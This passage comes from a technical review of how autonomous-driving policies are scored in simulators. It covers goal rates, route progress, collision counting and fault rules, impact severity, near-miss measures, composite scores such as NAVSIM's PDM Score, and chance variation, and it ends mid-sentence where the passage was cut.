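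Nocturne's speed condition gives little protection against rushing, because it applies only at the moment of arrival. A car can race along the route and brake at the end. Other benchmarks measure speed or comfort along the way:

- Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 evenly spaced points on the route, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. A car that hurries or dawdles stands out.
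- *Comfort by Construction* (2026) reports the goal rate next to the share of time steps with uncomfortable acceleration or jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. It leaves out the steps after a car arrives. Otherwise a car could brake violently, finish early and dilute its bad steps with idle ones.

The simplest addition to a results table is the average time to the goal, with the human's time to the same point beside it.

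### Arriving after a collision

"Goal rate" refers to two different measures. *Completion* counts every arrival, while *clean success* excludes arrivals in which the car collided or left the road. Bench2Drive's success rate is a stricter form of clean success because it also requires the car to obey the traffic rules.

Depending on the simulator's settings, a goal rate may count all arrivals or only those without a collision. Nocturne removes a policy's car when it hits something, so only collision-free arrivals count. In the 2025 study, Cornelisse and colleagues let cars drive on after a collision, so a car can crash and still be counted as reaching its goal.

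The published figures put a lower bound on how often vehicles collided and still reached their goals. On 10,000 held-out scenes, 99.81% of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided, 0.31% left the road, and 0.14% did none of the three. The 0.19% that missed their goals include that 0.14%, so only 0.05% of vehicles missed their goals and also collided or left the road. At least 0.39% must therefore have collided and still reached their goals, which is nearly nine in ten of the vehicles that collided.

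Clean success was between 99.11% and 99.42%, depending on how many vehicles both collided and left the road. This is less than one percentage point below 99.81%, but the failure rate is three to almost five times as high (0.58% to 0.89%, compared with 0.19%).

### Scores close to 100%

A goal rate of 99.81% leaves almost no room to show improvement on these scenes, so small choices in how goals are counted now matter as much as the driving. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that their figure is too optimistic because it includes many vehicles that start right next to their goals and only have to stay there. Excluding these vehicles lowers the goal rate to 99.40%, which roughly triples the share of missed goals.

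The choice of average has a similar effect. On the training scenes, the same policy scored 99.84% when the researchers averaged within each scene first and 99.72% when they weighted every vehicle equally. That 0.12-point gap is four times the gap between the training and held-out scenes, so averaging alone may explain a difference of a tenth of a point between two papers.

Counting solved scenes instead of individual vehicles leaves more room to measure improvement. A scene counts as solved only if every controlled vehicle reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The 2025 policy failed to solve about 9% of the held-out scenes (the paper gives both 862 and 896 out of 10,000). Most of these scenes contained a single failure. The measure also depends on how crowded the scenes are, because scenes with many vehicles are harder to solve.

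The goal rate can still distinguish between policies when the task changes. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy had reached every goal in 13 scenes with 27 vehicles. When they moved the goals behind the cars, the goal rate fell to 53.5%. Such goals are rare in the training data, where only 0.73% of vehicles made a U-turn and 1.13% drove in reverse, mostly to leave a parking space. After 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes, the policy reached all the goals again. It could therefore learn the manoeuvre quickly, but this test doesn't show whether it could turn around in a scene it had never seen.

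More realistic vehicle physics also makes the task harder. Most simulators for WOMD use a simple formula for how a car moves. Zhu and colleagues simulate suspension, wheels and road friction, and their policy reached 80.1% of its goals on 64 road layouts not used in training. Policies trained with this physics succeeded 99.5% of the time when moved to a simple vehicle model, but policies moved from the simple model to the realistic physics succeeded only 47.3% of the time. A goal rate near 100% in a simple simulator may therefore depend on cars that are easier to control than real ones.

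Scenes with more interaction also help show differences between planners. On Interactive1k, Distelzweig and colleagues found large differences in goal completion, and the rule-based PDM reached far fewer goals there than on Random1k.

### Route progress

The goal rate gives no credit to a car that stops 3 metres short after driving 80 metres. The *route progress ratio* does. Fu and colleagues compute it in Waymax by finding the point on the route nearest to the car and measuring how far along the route that point lies:

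$$\rho = \frac{d_x - d_p}{d_q - d_p}$$

Here $d_x$ is the distance along the route to the point nearest the car, and $d_p$ and $d_q$ are the distances to the human's first and last positions. The car that stopped 3 metres short scores about 96%.

The ratio can exceed 100% because the car can drive past the human's last position. The policies that Fu and colleagues tested scored between 80% and 215%. The highest score came from a reinforcement-learning policy whose reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road. It drove much further than the human and collided in 4.9% of runs, so a higher ratio does not mean better driving.

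Short human routes can inflate the average. Suppose one human drives 100 metres and another moves 2 metres in a traffic jam, while the policy drives 100 and 20 metres. The two ratios are 100% and 1,000%, which average 550%, but the policy drives only 18% further than the humans in total. If the human does not move, the formula divides by zero.

This may explain why the two policies of Sisask and colleagues scored 207% and 162% on route progress but 137% and 120% on "total driven ratio". They list Gigaflow at 146% and 107% on the same two measures.

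Cornelisse and colleagues (June 2026) set the ratio to 100% as soon as a car reaches its goal and leaves the scene. This prevents most of the inflation but hides differences between good policies. In replayed traffic, plain self-play scored 100.0% and self-play with 30 minutes of human data scored 99.8%, although plain self-play caused three times as many collisions.

### Miss rate

*Miss rate*, a measure from traffic forecasting, is the share of vehicles whose final displacement error exceeds a threshold, often 2 metres. Forecasters usually make several predictions per vehicle and count a miss only if all of them exceed the threshold, which makes the measure more lenient.

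For a single run, the miss rate differs from the goal rate in timing. A car avoids a miss only if it is near the human's last position when the human was there, but it can reach the goal at any time before the deadline. A car that arrives in half the human's time and drives on has reached its goal but counts as a miss. Every car that avoids a miss also reaches its goal, provided that the goal rule checks only position and uses the same radius, the car stays in the simulation, and the deadline is no earlier than the end of the recording. The goal rate is then at least 100% minus the miss rate, and any excess is the share of cars that reached the goal but were not near it when the recording ended.

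## Counting collisions

A car that reaches its goal may still have crashed on the way, so collisions must be counted separately. The same driving can have a collision rate of 4% or 20% depending on the counting rules, and a policy with a lower collision rate than another can still cause more collisions.

### When two vehicles touch

Most simulators represent each road user as a rectangle turned to its heading, and they register a contact when two rectangles overlap. Two rectangles are apart exactly when a straight line parallel to one of their sides fits between them, so the simulator has to check only four directions. Let $c_i$ be the centre of vehicle $i$, $L_i$ and $W_i$ its length and width, and $u_i$ and $w_i$ the directions along and across it. In any direction $n$, the vehicle extends this far from its centre:

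$$r_i(n) = \tfrac{L_i}{2}\,|u_i \cdot n| + \tfrac{W_i}{2}\,|w_i \cdot n|$$

Vehicles $i$ and $j$ overlap if the following holds for all four directions $u_i$, $w_i$, $u_j$ and $w_j$:

$$|(c_j - c_i)\cdot n| \le r_i(n) + r_j(n)$$

Two cars that are 1.8 metres wide and drive side by side with their centres 2 metres apart are not touching, because the condition fails in the direction across them.

A simulator can miss a collision if it checks for overlap too rarely. A 4.5-metre car travelling at 15 metres per second overlaps a half-metre-wide pedestrian for a third of a second. A simulator that checks every tenth of a second always catches this, but one that checks every half second misses it a third of the time. The recordings behind NAVSIM give positions only every half second, so Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues fill in the positions between them and check ten times a second (*Supplementary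 Material for NAVSIM*).

A simpler test uses only the distance between centres. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) study robots moving through crowds and count a collision when the robot's planned position comes within 0.6 metres of a person. This is reasonable for people and small robots, which are about as wide as they are long. No single distance works for cars, because two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide touch at a centre distance of 1.8 metres when side by side and 4.5 metres when one is behind the other. A threshold of 1.8 metres would miss a rear-end collision until the cars overlapped by 2.7 metres, and a threshold of 4.5 metres would count every car passed in the next lane as a collision.

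### Occupancy grids and nuScenes

Another method divides the map into square cells and marks those that a road user covers. It has caused problems in open-loop tests on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes. In these tests, a model typically plans the next three seconds from camera images, and the evaluator checks whether the planned path runs into an occupied cell. Half-metre cells can extend an object by almost half a metre if every cell it touches counts as occupied, but the grid can miss a light contact if only cells whose centre lies inside the object count.

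*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to the human drivers' own paths. The drivers hit nothing, but 2.0% of the validation samples registered a collision with 0.5-metre cells, and 3.0% did with 0.6-metre cells. Zhai and colleagues also built a small network whose only input is the car's own motion. Its average collision rate was 0.19%, against 0.14% for VAD, a model that uses cameras. That gap amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819, far fewer than the false collisions.

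VAD's rate is far below the human's 2.0%, probably because scoring programs leave out the moments when the human's own path overlaps an obstacle. *GridDriver* (2026) still uses such a program. The exclusion removes false contacts, but it also removes any real contact the model has at those moments, which tend to have the least room.

*SparseDrive* (2024) also corrects for changes in the tested car's heading, which earlier programs ignored. After a right-angle turn, the car's rectangle would still point in its original direction, so it would stick out 1.35 metres too far on each side and stop 1.35 metres short of the front bumper. It could then touch a parked car that the real car would clear, or miss one that the real car would hit. *SparseDrive* rotates the rectangle along the planned path and tests for overlap directly, without a grid. *DriveMamba* (2026) does the same and rescores older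 models for its comparison. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) keeps the grid but shrinks the cells to 0.1 metres.

Dauner and colleagues list four differences between published nuScenes evaluations: the size of the cells, which objects count, which moments are left out, and how results are averaged over time. The averaging method can change a result sixfold. According to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), the code for VAD averages results from the first half second to the stated time, while the code for UniAD, another camera-based model, follows a different protocol. Suppose a planned path is clear for five half-second steps and hits a car at the sixth. The three-second result is one collision if the evaluator counts only that moment, but one sixth of a collision if the evaluator averages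 over all six steps.

Even the number of samples varies. Zhai and colleagues mention 4,819, while *GridDriver* uses 6,019 from the 150 validation scenes. The difference is exactly eight samples per scene, which suggests that the smaller set leaves out samples too close to the start or end of a recording.

The usual nuScenes collision rate also ignores the road edge. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts contacts with the mapped boundary separately and finds an average rate of 1.92% for VAD. That is more than ten times the rate at which VAD's paths hit other road users in Zhai and colleagues' table.

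### Vehicles, scenes and averages

In Nocturne, the collision rate is the share of vehicles that touch another vehicle or a road edge. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that other papers report the share of scenes with at least one collision between vehicles. Suppose a test has 100 scenes with 10 vehicles each, and one pair of vehicles collides in each of 20 scenes. Then 40 of the 1,000 vehicles have collided (4%), but 20 of the 100 scenes contain a collision (20%). If the 20 colliding pairs were all in four scenes, both rates would be 4%.

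In general, suppose that every scene has $N$ tested vehicles and that they can hit only one another. If $p$ is the share of vehicles that collide, the share $s$ of scenes with a collision lies within these limits:

$$p \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \tfrac{N}{2}\,p\right)$$

The factor of one half applies when every collision involves at least two tested vehicles, so it doesn't apply if they can also hit road edges or replayed traffic. With one tested vehicle per scene, the share of vehicles that collide equals the share of scenes with a collision.

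In 2025, Cornelisse and colleagues averaged collision rates both by scene and by vehicle. If two of four vehicles collide in one scene and none of 36 collide in another, the collision rate is 25% averaged by scene and 5% averaged by vehicle. The share of scenes with at least one collision is 50%.

On Cornelisse and colleagues' training scenes, the collision rate was 0.38% averaged by scene and 0.26% averaged by vehicle. The off-road rate was 0.26% by scene and 0.35% by vehicle. The lower collision rate by vehicle is surprising, because they found high collision rates in crowded scenes, which count for more in that average. Leaving out vehicles that start next to their goals raises the collision rate to 0.5% and the off-road rate to 0.6%.

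Seo and colleagues use another denominator, the robot's planned positions. Each plan has 12 positions, and their best model puts the robot too close to a person in 0.74% of all planned positions. The share of plans that fail could therefore be anywhere from 0.74%, if the robot is too close at all 12 positions in each failed plan, to 8.9%, if it is too close at only one.

The count also depends on what the simulator does with vehicles after they collide. If it lets them keep driving, one car may hit three others in turn, so four vehicles have collided. If it removes both vehicles at the first contact, only two have.

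### Who caused the contact

Since replayed cars cannot brake for the tested car, it is debatable whether every contact with them should count against the policy.

The simplest response is to report contacts by where they occur on the tested car. Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Driver*, did this for 25-second runs in replayed traffic. Besides behaviour cloning, they tested two policies that learned partly from their own simulated driving. These are the contacts per 1,000 miles:

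| Policy | Front | Side | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 79 | 395 | 997 |
| Behaviour cloning with disturbed trajectories | 16 | 56 | 411 |
| Multi-step prediction | 18 | 55 | 125 |
| Urban Driver | 15 | 46 | 101 |

Rear contacts are the largest group in every row. Behaviour cloning with disturbed trajectories had 483 contacts in total and multi-step prediction had 198, but excluding rear contacts they had 72 and 73. The replayed cars could not brake for any of the four policies, so the tenfold range in rear contacts must come mostly from how the policies drove.

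Other evaluators use a fixed rule to decide whether a contact is *at-fault*, meaning that the tested car caused it. In NAVSIM, Dauner and colleagues count the tested car as at fault in three cases: it hits something stationary, its front hits anything, or its side makes contact while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane. A collision with a traffic cone or similar object carries half the penalty of one with a road user.

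Cornelisse and colleagues (June 2026) follow NAVSIM but reduce the rule to two conditions. The other vehicle must be in front of the tested car at impact, and the tested car's velocity must point towards it. The two conditions are nearly the same for a car driving forwards, because it moves in the direction it faces.

BehaviorBench has a longer rule based on nuPlan. Distelzweig and colleagues blame the tested car for a side or rear contact if it was changing lanes, which they infer when it overlaps at least two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 metres. They always blame it for contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. The rules disagree in several ordinary situations:

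| Situation | June 2026 study | NAVSIM | BehaviorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested car drives into the car ahead | at fault | at fault | at fault |
| A car hits the stationary tested car | not at fault | not at fault | not at fault |
| A pedestrian walks into the stationary tested car | not at fault | not at fault | at fault |
| Tested car changes lanes into a car beside it | at fault only if that car is in front | at fault | at fault |
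| Tested car reverses into a parked car | not at fault | at fault | at fault |

Reversing matters because self-play can teach a policy to drive backwards. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) closes a related gap in NAVSIM's rule by never counting a contact as a rear-end collision if the tested car was moving backwards. Some differences between rules come from the data rather than from a view about blame. One *ReactBench-AD* test set has no map, so the evaluator cannot detect lane changes, and side contacts with vehicles in that set never count as at-fault.

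### The June 2026 self-play study

Cornelisse and colleagues' main result depends on the fault rule. They trained a network with about 650,000 parameters by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road.

For the policies with human data, self-play minimised this sum, in which $\pi$ is the new policy and $\tau$ the fixed imitation policy:

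$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning objective. The second measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of the imitation policy, and is weighted by $\lambda = 0.075$. It averages over observations $o$ from the new policy's own driving, so the human data also influences the policy in situations that no human driver got into.

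Each policy then drove the recording car in 10,000 held-out scenes with replayed traffic. Subtracting at-fault contacts from all contacts gives the last column:

| Policy | All contacts | At-fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
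| Self-play with 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| SMART, 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault contacts by two thirds but all contacts by only a quarter. The stated margins overlap for all contacts (2.7 ± 0.5 and 2.0 ± 0.4) but not for at-fault contacts. SMART needed far more data to reach a similar level. With 30 minutes of recordings, it caused a collision in 12.5% of runs.

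The rule also changes the ranking. Plain self-play collides less often than either SMART or self-play with 10 minutes of human data, but it is at fault more often than both. Adding the human data would therefore seem to make the policy worse if every contact were counted.

Contacts that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3% with 30 minutes of data, partly because the slower policies' runs lasted about 1.7 times as long and gave other cars more time to hit them. The extra time alone would raise the rate from 0.6% to 1.0%. The rest of the increase may be chance, or the slower cars may have been in the way of replayed vehicles more often.

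### Where the fault rule goes wrong

A policy can cause a rear-end crash without being at fault under any of these rules. For example, a policy driving at 15 metres per second might brake for no reason at 8 metres per second squared, with a replayed car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The replayed car would hit it 2.3 seconds later. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would stop 5 metres short, so this collision is an artefact of the replay. With a 10-metre gap, the same driver would hit the tested car with a speed difference of 8 metres per second. These rules treat both cases alike, even though the policy's braking would cause a crash on a real road in the second.

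If most contacts that were not the policy's fault happened because the traffic could not respond, they should be rarer when the other cars can brake. Cornelisse and colleagues' results for the 200 interactive scenes allow a rough check. For the five self-play policies they trained on the most scenes, these contacts occurred in 2.1% to 3.9% of runs with replayed traffic and 2.8% to 4.3% of runs with IDM traffic. An IDM car brakes only for the vehicle ahead, so many of these contacts may have been side impacts at junctions. The study does not separate side and rear contacts, so it is unclear how many the policies provoked.

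The rule can also assign fault unfairly. When a replayed car cuts in and leaves no room, as in some of the interactive scenes, the front of the tested car hits it, so the tested car is counted as at fault. Cornelisse and colleagues describe testing collision avoidance fairly as an open problem.

An alternative is to compare the tested car with a reference driver in the same situation. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a collision with the other vehicle's path unchanged, while a standard braking model controls the tested car's speed along its original path. The collision was preventable if the braking model avoids it. Because the model cannot swerve, some of the remaining collisions may also have been preventable, so the method gives a lower limit on the number of preventable collisions. The same comparison could identify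 collisions caused by needless braking, since a reference driver who kept going would not have been hit.

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) searches more widely. It adds a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that emerges from a hidden place in a WOMD scene, then tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and swerving from the moment it becomes visible. If at least one is safe, the collision was avoidable by reacting. If none is safe but one would be with an earlier view of the hazard, the driver would have had to anticipate it. In matched encounters with cyclists, the rule-based planner PDM collided far less often when it had more warning, in 5.5% of cases with the longest warning compared with 59.1% with the shortest. The search still uses a fault rule for contacts with the surrounding traffic, so it does not remove the problem entirely.

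*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) assigns fault to both vehicles when neither is clearly behind the other. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) applies a rule like NAVSIM's to the surrounding cars, to count how often a traffic model causes a collision with the tested car. With any of these methods, reporting all contacts alongside the at-fault ones, divided into front, side and rear, lets readers see how much a result depends on the rule.

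### How hard the vehicles hit

A collision rate gives a scrape in a car park the same weight as a crash at a junction. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore also measured the change in the tested car's velocity at impact, $\Delta v$, which is a strong predictor of injury to the people inside. For vehicle $i$ in a collision with $j$:

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{m_j}{m_i + m_j}\,(1+e)\,\max\big(0,\; (v_i - v_j)\cdot \hat{n}\big)$$

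Here $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the masses, $v_i$ and $v_j$ the velocities, and $\hat{n}$ the direction from the centre of $i$ to the centre of $j$. The last factor is the speed at which the two approach each other. Cornelisse and colleagues print its two velocities in the opposite order, which would give zero for approaching vehicles, so this is presumably a misprint. The number $e$ describes how much the two bounce apart, and they set it to 0.1. They estimate a vehicle's mass from its size, with 1,500 kilograms for a typical saloon, and use 75 kilograms for a pedestrian.

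If a car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary car of the same mass, each car's velocity changes by 5.5 metres per second. The results for at-fault contacts were:

| | Self-play, no human data | Self-play with human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault contacts | 213 | 62 |
| Mean $\Delta v$ | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Largest $\Delta v$ | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Above 1 mph | 94.2% | 96.1% |
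| Above 5 mph | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The risk of serious injury rises substantially when a collision changes a car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, or 6.7 metres per second. Two cars of equal mass reach that threshold when they approach each other at about 12 metres per second. Minor contacts are about equally common in both columns, and the columns differ mostly in severe collisions.

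The percentages do not fit the numbers of contacts in the first row. The 2.0% cannot come from 62 contacts, because one contact would be 1.6% and two would be 3.2%. All three percentages in the right-hand column fit 51 contacts, so the 2.0% is a single crash. Those in the left-hand column fit 86 or 172 contacts, so the 23.3% is either 20 or 40 crashes. The mean speed on the left is also too low, because the shares above 5 and 15 miles per hour imply a mean of at least 2.4 metres per second. Some contacts may be missing from the percentages. The large difference in severe crashes is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2.0% is less precise than it looks because it is based on one crash.

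The formula also seriously understates the severity of collisions with pedestrians, because it measures only the tested car's change in velocity. If the car hits a pedestrian at 10 metres per second, its own velocity changes by only 0.5 metres per second, barely above the 1-mile-per-hour threshold, while the pedestrian's changes by 10.5 metres per second. A fatal collision would therefore count as a minor contact. Calculating $\Delta v$ for both parties and reporting the larger value would fix this.

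*ReactBench-AD* instead records how fast the tested car was moving just before its first at-fault contact. This speed directly shows the danger to a pedestrian, but it understates the severity of a head-on crash in which the tested car is slow and the other car is fast.

### Near misses

A car that passes a cyclist with five centimetres to spare has the same collision count as one that leaves two metres. Near misses are more frequent than collisions, so counting them can reveal differences between policies that rarely crash.

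The most common measure is *time to collision*, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car that follows another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{behind}} - v_{\text{ahead}}}$$

A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary queue 8 metres away has a time to collision of 0.8 seconds. In NAVSIM, Dauner and colleagues project the tested car forwards at every time step and fail the run on time to collision if the car would collide within 0.9 seconds. They ignore some projected contacts, such as those with vehicles behind the car.

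In the unfiltered scenes, human driving lost 0.6% of the available points for at-fault collisions and 2.1% for time to collision. A car that kept its speed and heading constant lost 6.9% and 11.2%, respectively. The human's near misses need the same caution as the human's collisions, because a misplaced bounding box can produce either.

Time to collision is calculated as if nobody will brake or turn. On a bend, a well-driven car's path, projected straight ahead, may run into oncoming traffic that the car would never meet. The measure also misses some dangerous driving. A car following one metre behind another at the same speed of 15 metres per second has an infinite time to collision, even though its driver would have less than a tenth of a second to respond if the car in front braked. *Time headway*, the time the car needs to cover the gap, detects this, and the smallest sideways distance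 detects the close pass of the cyclist.

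## Combining the numbers and comparing two policies

Suppose a policy reaches its goal in 90% of runs and collides in 15%. If cars keep driving after a collision, the share of runs that reach the goal without colliding could be anywhere from 75%, if every run with a collision still reaches its goal, to 85%, if every run that misses its goal also has a collision. A fair comparison of two policies therefore needs either both outcomes for each run or a stated rule for combining the rates, along with an estimate of how much of the difference between the policies is due to chance.

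### Joint outcomes

Let $g$ be the goal rate, $c$ the collision rate and $s$ the share of runs that reach the goal without a collision. If cars drive on after a contact, the two rates only limit $s$ to a range:

$$\max(0,\; g-c) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(g,\; 1-c)$$

Because Nocturne removes a policy's vehicle when it collides, $s$ equals $g$ there, and subtraction gives the share of vehicles that did neither:

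| | Reached the goal | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPO | 71.7% | 20.3% | 8.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 25.3% | 38.2% | 36.5% |

Collisions make up 72% of APPO's failures but only 51% of behaviour cloning's. Work to improve the APPO policy would start with how it handles other vehicles and road edges, whereas the cloned policy also needs to learn to reach its goal.

Adding up separate failure rates overstates the share of failed runs when one run can fail in several ways. When Bronstein and colleagues tested behaviour cloning without route information, it left the route in 9.63% of segments, collided in 4.53% and left the road in 2.21%. These rates add up to 16.37%, but only 13.93% of segments failed. For the best policy, the rates added up to 1.83%, and 1.78% of segments failed. Adding the separate rates would therefore put the two policies 14.5 percentage points apart, when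 their success rates differed by 12.2 points.

### Ways to combine them

A table of every measure loses the least information, and sometimes it is enough to rank two policies. APPO beats behaviour cloning on all four of Nocturne's measures, so it ranks higher under any sensible weighting. When each policy is better on some measures, ranking them requires deciding which measures matter more.

The simplest combined measure is the clean success rate, which is how often a vehicle reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. Cornelisse and colleagues use it as their overall score. It needs no explicit weights, but it treats a serious crash and a late arrival as equally bad.

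Several benchmarks multiply pass-or-fail terms by a weighted average of quality measures. As *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out, a zero in any multiplied term makes the whole score zero, while the averaged terms allow compromises, for instance between comfort and progress. In BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues score each run as follows:

$$\text{score} = (1-A)(1-R)\,G\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\big)$$

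$A$ is 1 if the car caused a collision, $R$ is 1 if it left the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reached its goal. $S_{\text{alignment}}$ is the share of time steps in which the car's heading is within 15 degrees of the nearest lane's. $S_{\text{centre}}$ falls from 1 to 0 as the car's average distance from the lane centre grows to 2 metres. $S_{\text{comfort}}$ falls as the number of time steps with strong acceleration or jerk increases.

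The score in NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues call the PDM Score because the PDM planner uses the same function to choose its path, has the same structure:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, and $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. $EP$ is the car's progress as a share of what PDM could safely have achieved. $TTC$ is 1 if the car keeps a safe time to collision, and $C$ is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

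nuPlan's closed-loop score, which Dauner and colleagues set out in their work on PDM, has two more multiplied terms. One penalises driving into oncoming traffic, and the other is 0 if the car makes less than 20% of the human's progress. The average gives progress and time to collision a weight of 5 each, the speed limit 4 and comfort 2.

These formulas treat timid driving very differently, because progress is a multiplied term in some and an averaged term in others. The table applies them to three imaginary cars that are perfect in every other respect:

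| Car | NAVSIM | nuPlan, closed loop | BehaviorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves off | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Covers half the distance | 79% | 84% | 0% |
| Hits another car and is at fault | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In NAVSIM, a car that never moves gets the same score as one that drives perfectly in seven of twelve scenes and crashes in the other five. BehaviorBench, by contrast, gives no credit to a car that stops just outside the goal radius.

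The second version of NAVSIM is kinder still to the car that never moves off. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), it multiplies in two more terms, for driving direction and traffic lights. It also splits comfort into two measures and adds one for lane keeping:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

Progress now makes up 31% of the average instead of 42%, so the stationary car would score 69% if it stood properly in its lane. The new version also waives a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains. This removes some labelling errors, but it can also excuse a real mistake that the policy shares with the human. The official scoring program later changed how it applies this waiver, so a composite score needs to be reported with its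 version number as well as its formula. *DriveFuture* (2026) lists scores from before and after the change under different names.

### One comparison with two winners

A weighted sum is the most flexible way to combine rates, and it shows most plainly how much the ranking can depend on the weights. Distelzweig and colleagues' results for Random1k in replayed traffic include a fast, somewhat unsafe policy (PPO, trained by self-play) and a timid, safer one (the rule-based PDM):

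| | PPO | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 82.0% | 60.1% |
| Caused a collision | 9.5% | 4.1% |
| Left the road | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| None of these | 8.1% | 34.4% |
| BehaviorBench score | 53.1 | 56.7 |

A run ends at the first contact, so every run in the table that reaches the goal is free of collisions. PPO leads PDM by 22 points on clean success, but PDM leads by 3.6 on the BehaviorBench score.

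The difference comes from the quality terms. Dividing each score by the goal rate gives an average quality of 0.65 for PPO's successful runs and 0.94 for PDM's. Comfort accounts for much of this. PPO's comfort score was only 27 out of 100, compared with 89 for PDM, and its training reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road. If the designers had given comfort's weight of 0.2 to lane alignment instead, PPO would have won by roughly 60 to 56. (This estimate uses average quality over all runs, which for the original weights gives scores about 1.4 points too low for both policies.)

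A weighted sum can include safety directly in the comparison. If each arrival adds 1 point and each at-fault collision subtracts $w$ points, then over 100 runs PPO scores $82.0 - 9.5w$ and PDM scores $60.1 - 4.1w$. PPO scores higher only if $w$ is below about 4.1, so the choice depends on whether one at-fault collision is worse than about four missed goals.

On a real road, a crash is much worse than a missed goal, which may only mean arriving a few seconds late, but training rewards often use a much lower $w$. With Cornelisse and colleagues' penalties of 0.75 and 1, PPO would score much better than the other policy. Such weights may work well for training, where a large penalty can teach a policy to stay still, but they don't reflect a considered judgement of how bad a crash is.

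### Where displacement error fits in

None of the scores in this comparison includes ADE or FDE. Dauner and colleagues left displacement error out of NAVSIM because that metric penalises even safe paths for differing from the human's. Distelzweig and colleagues report ADE separately, as one measure of how realistic their traffic models are.

nuPlan does use both errors, but only in its open-loop score. ADE and FDE have a weight of 1 each, and the matching heading errors have a weight of 2 each. The credit for ADE falls in a straight line from 1 at zero metres to 0 at 8 metres. On that scale, the car in the earlier example that drove 1 metre per second too fast would get 0.49, and the car that failed to brake in the last second would get 0.99. Any formula that adds metres to collisions needs an exchange rate between them, and there is no obvious one. It is more informative to put ADE in its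 own column as a measure of resemblance to the human.

### For and against a single score

Some decisions require a single ranking of policies. The 2024 NAVSIM challenge received 463 entries from 143 teams, and the organisers had to name a winner. An engineer who saves a copy of the network every hour during training also needs a rule for choosing one.

Dauner and colleagues took their weights from the PDM planner and the 2023 nuPlan challenge and checked how much those weights mattered. The top three entries kept their places when all the averaged terms had equal weight. Anyone who publishes a composite score could run this check with almost no extra work. It doesn't test the multiplied terms, though, which affect the score much more.

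A single score can also hide a trade-off. In replayed traffic, Cornelisse and colleagues' plain self-play policy had a clean-success score of 0.967, and the version with 30 minutes of human data had 0.968. But adding the human data cut the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7% and raised the off-road rate from 0.6% to 1.4%.

Developers also design planners to raise published scores. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid planner that follows PDM where it can and otherwise tests several of PPO's preferred actions, choosing the one that scores best under the benchmark's own formula. It scored 61.3 in the test above, higher than either PDM or PPO alone, but its at-fault collision rate of 7.7% was still almost twice PDM's. The winner of the NAVSIM challenge learned to predict the components of the score and chose its path partly by those predictions. Both approaches are legitimate and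 may produce better driving, but a high score is weaker evidence when the planner has optimised that score. For this reason, Bronstein and colleagues deliberately kept their evaluation measures out of training.

Dauner and colleagues expect that evaluation with several objectives may become necessary. Until then, it makes sense to publish a composite score only alongside its components, so readers can apply their own weights.

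### How much of a gap is chance

A different draw of scenes would give a somewhat different collision rate. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent runs ends in a collision, the *standard error*, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is:

$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For two policies tested on separate sets of scenes, the standard error of the difference is:

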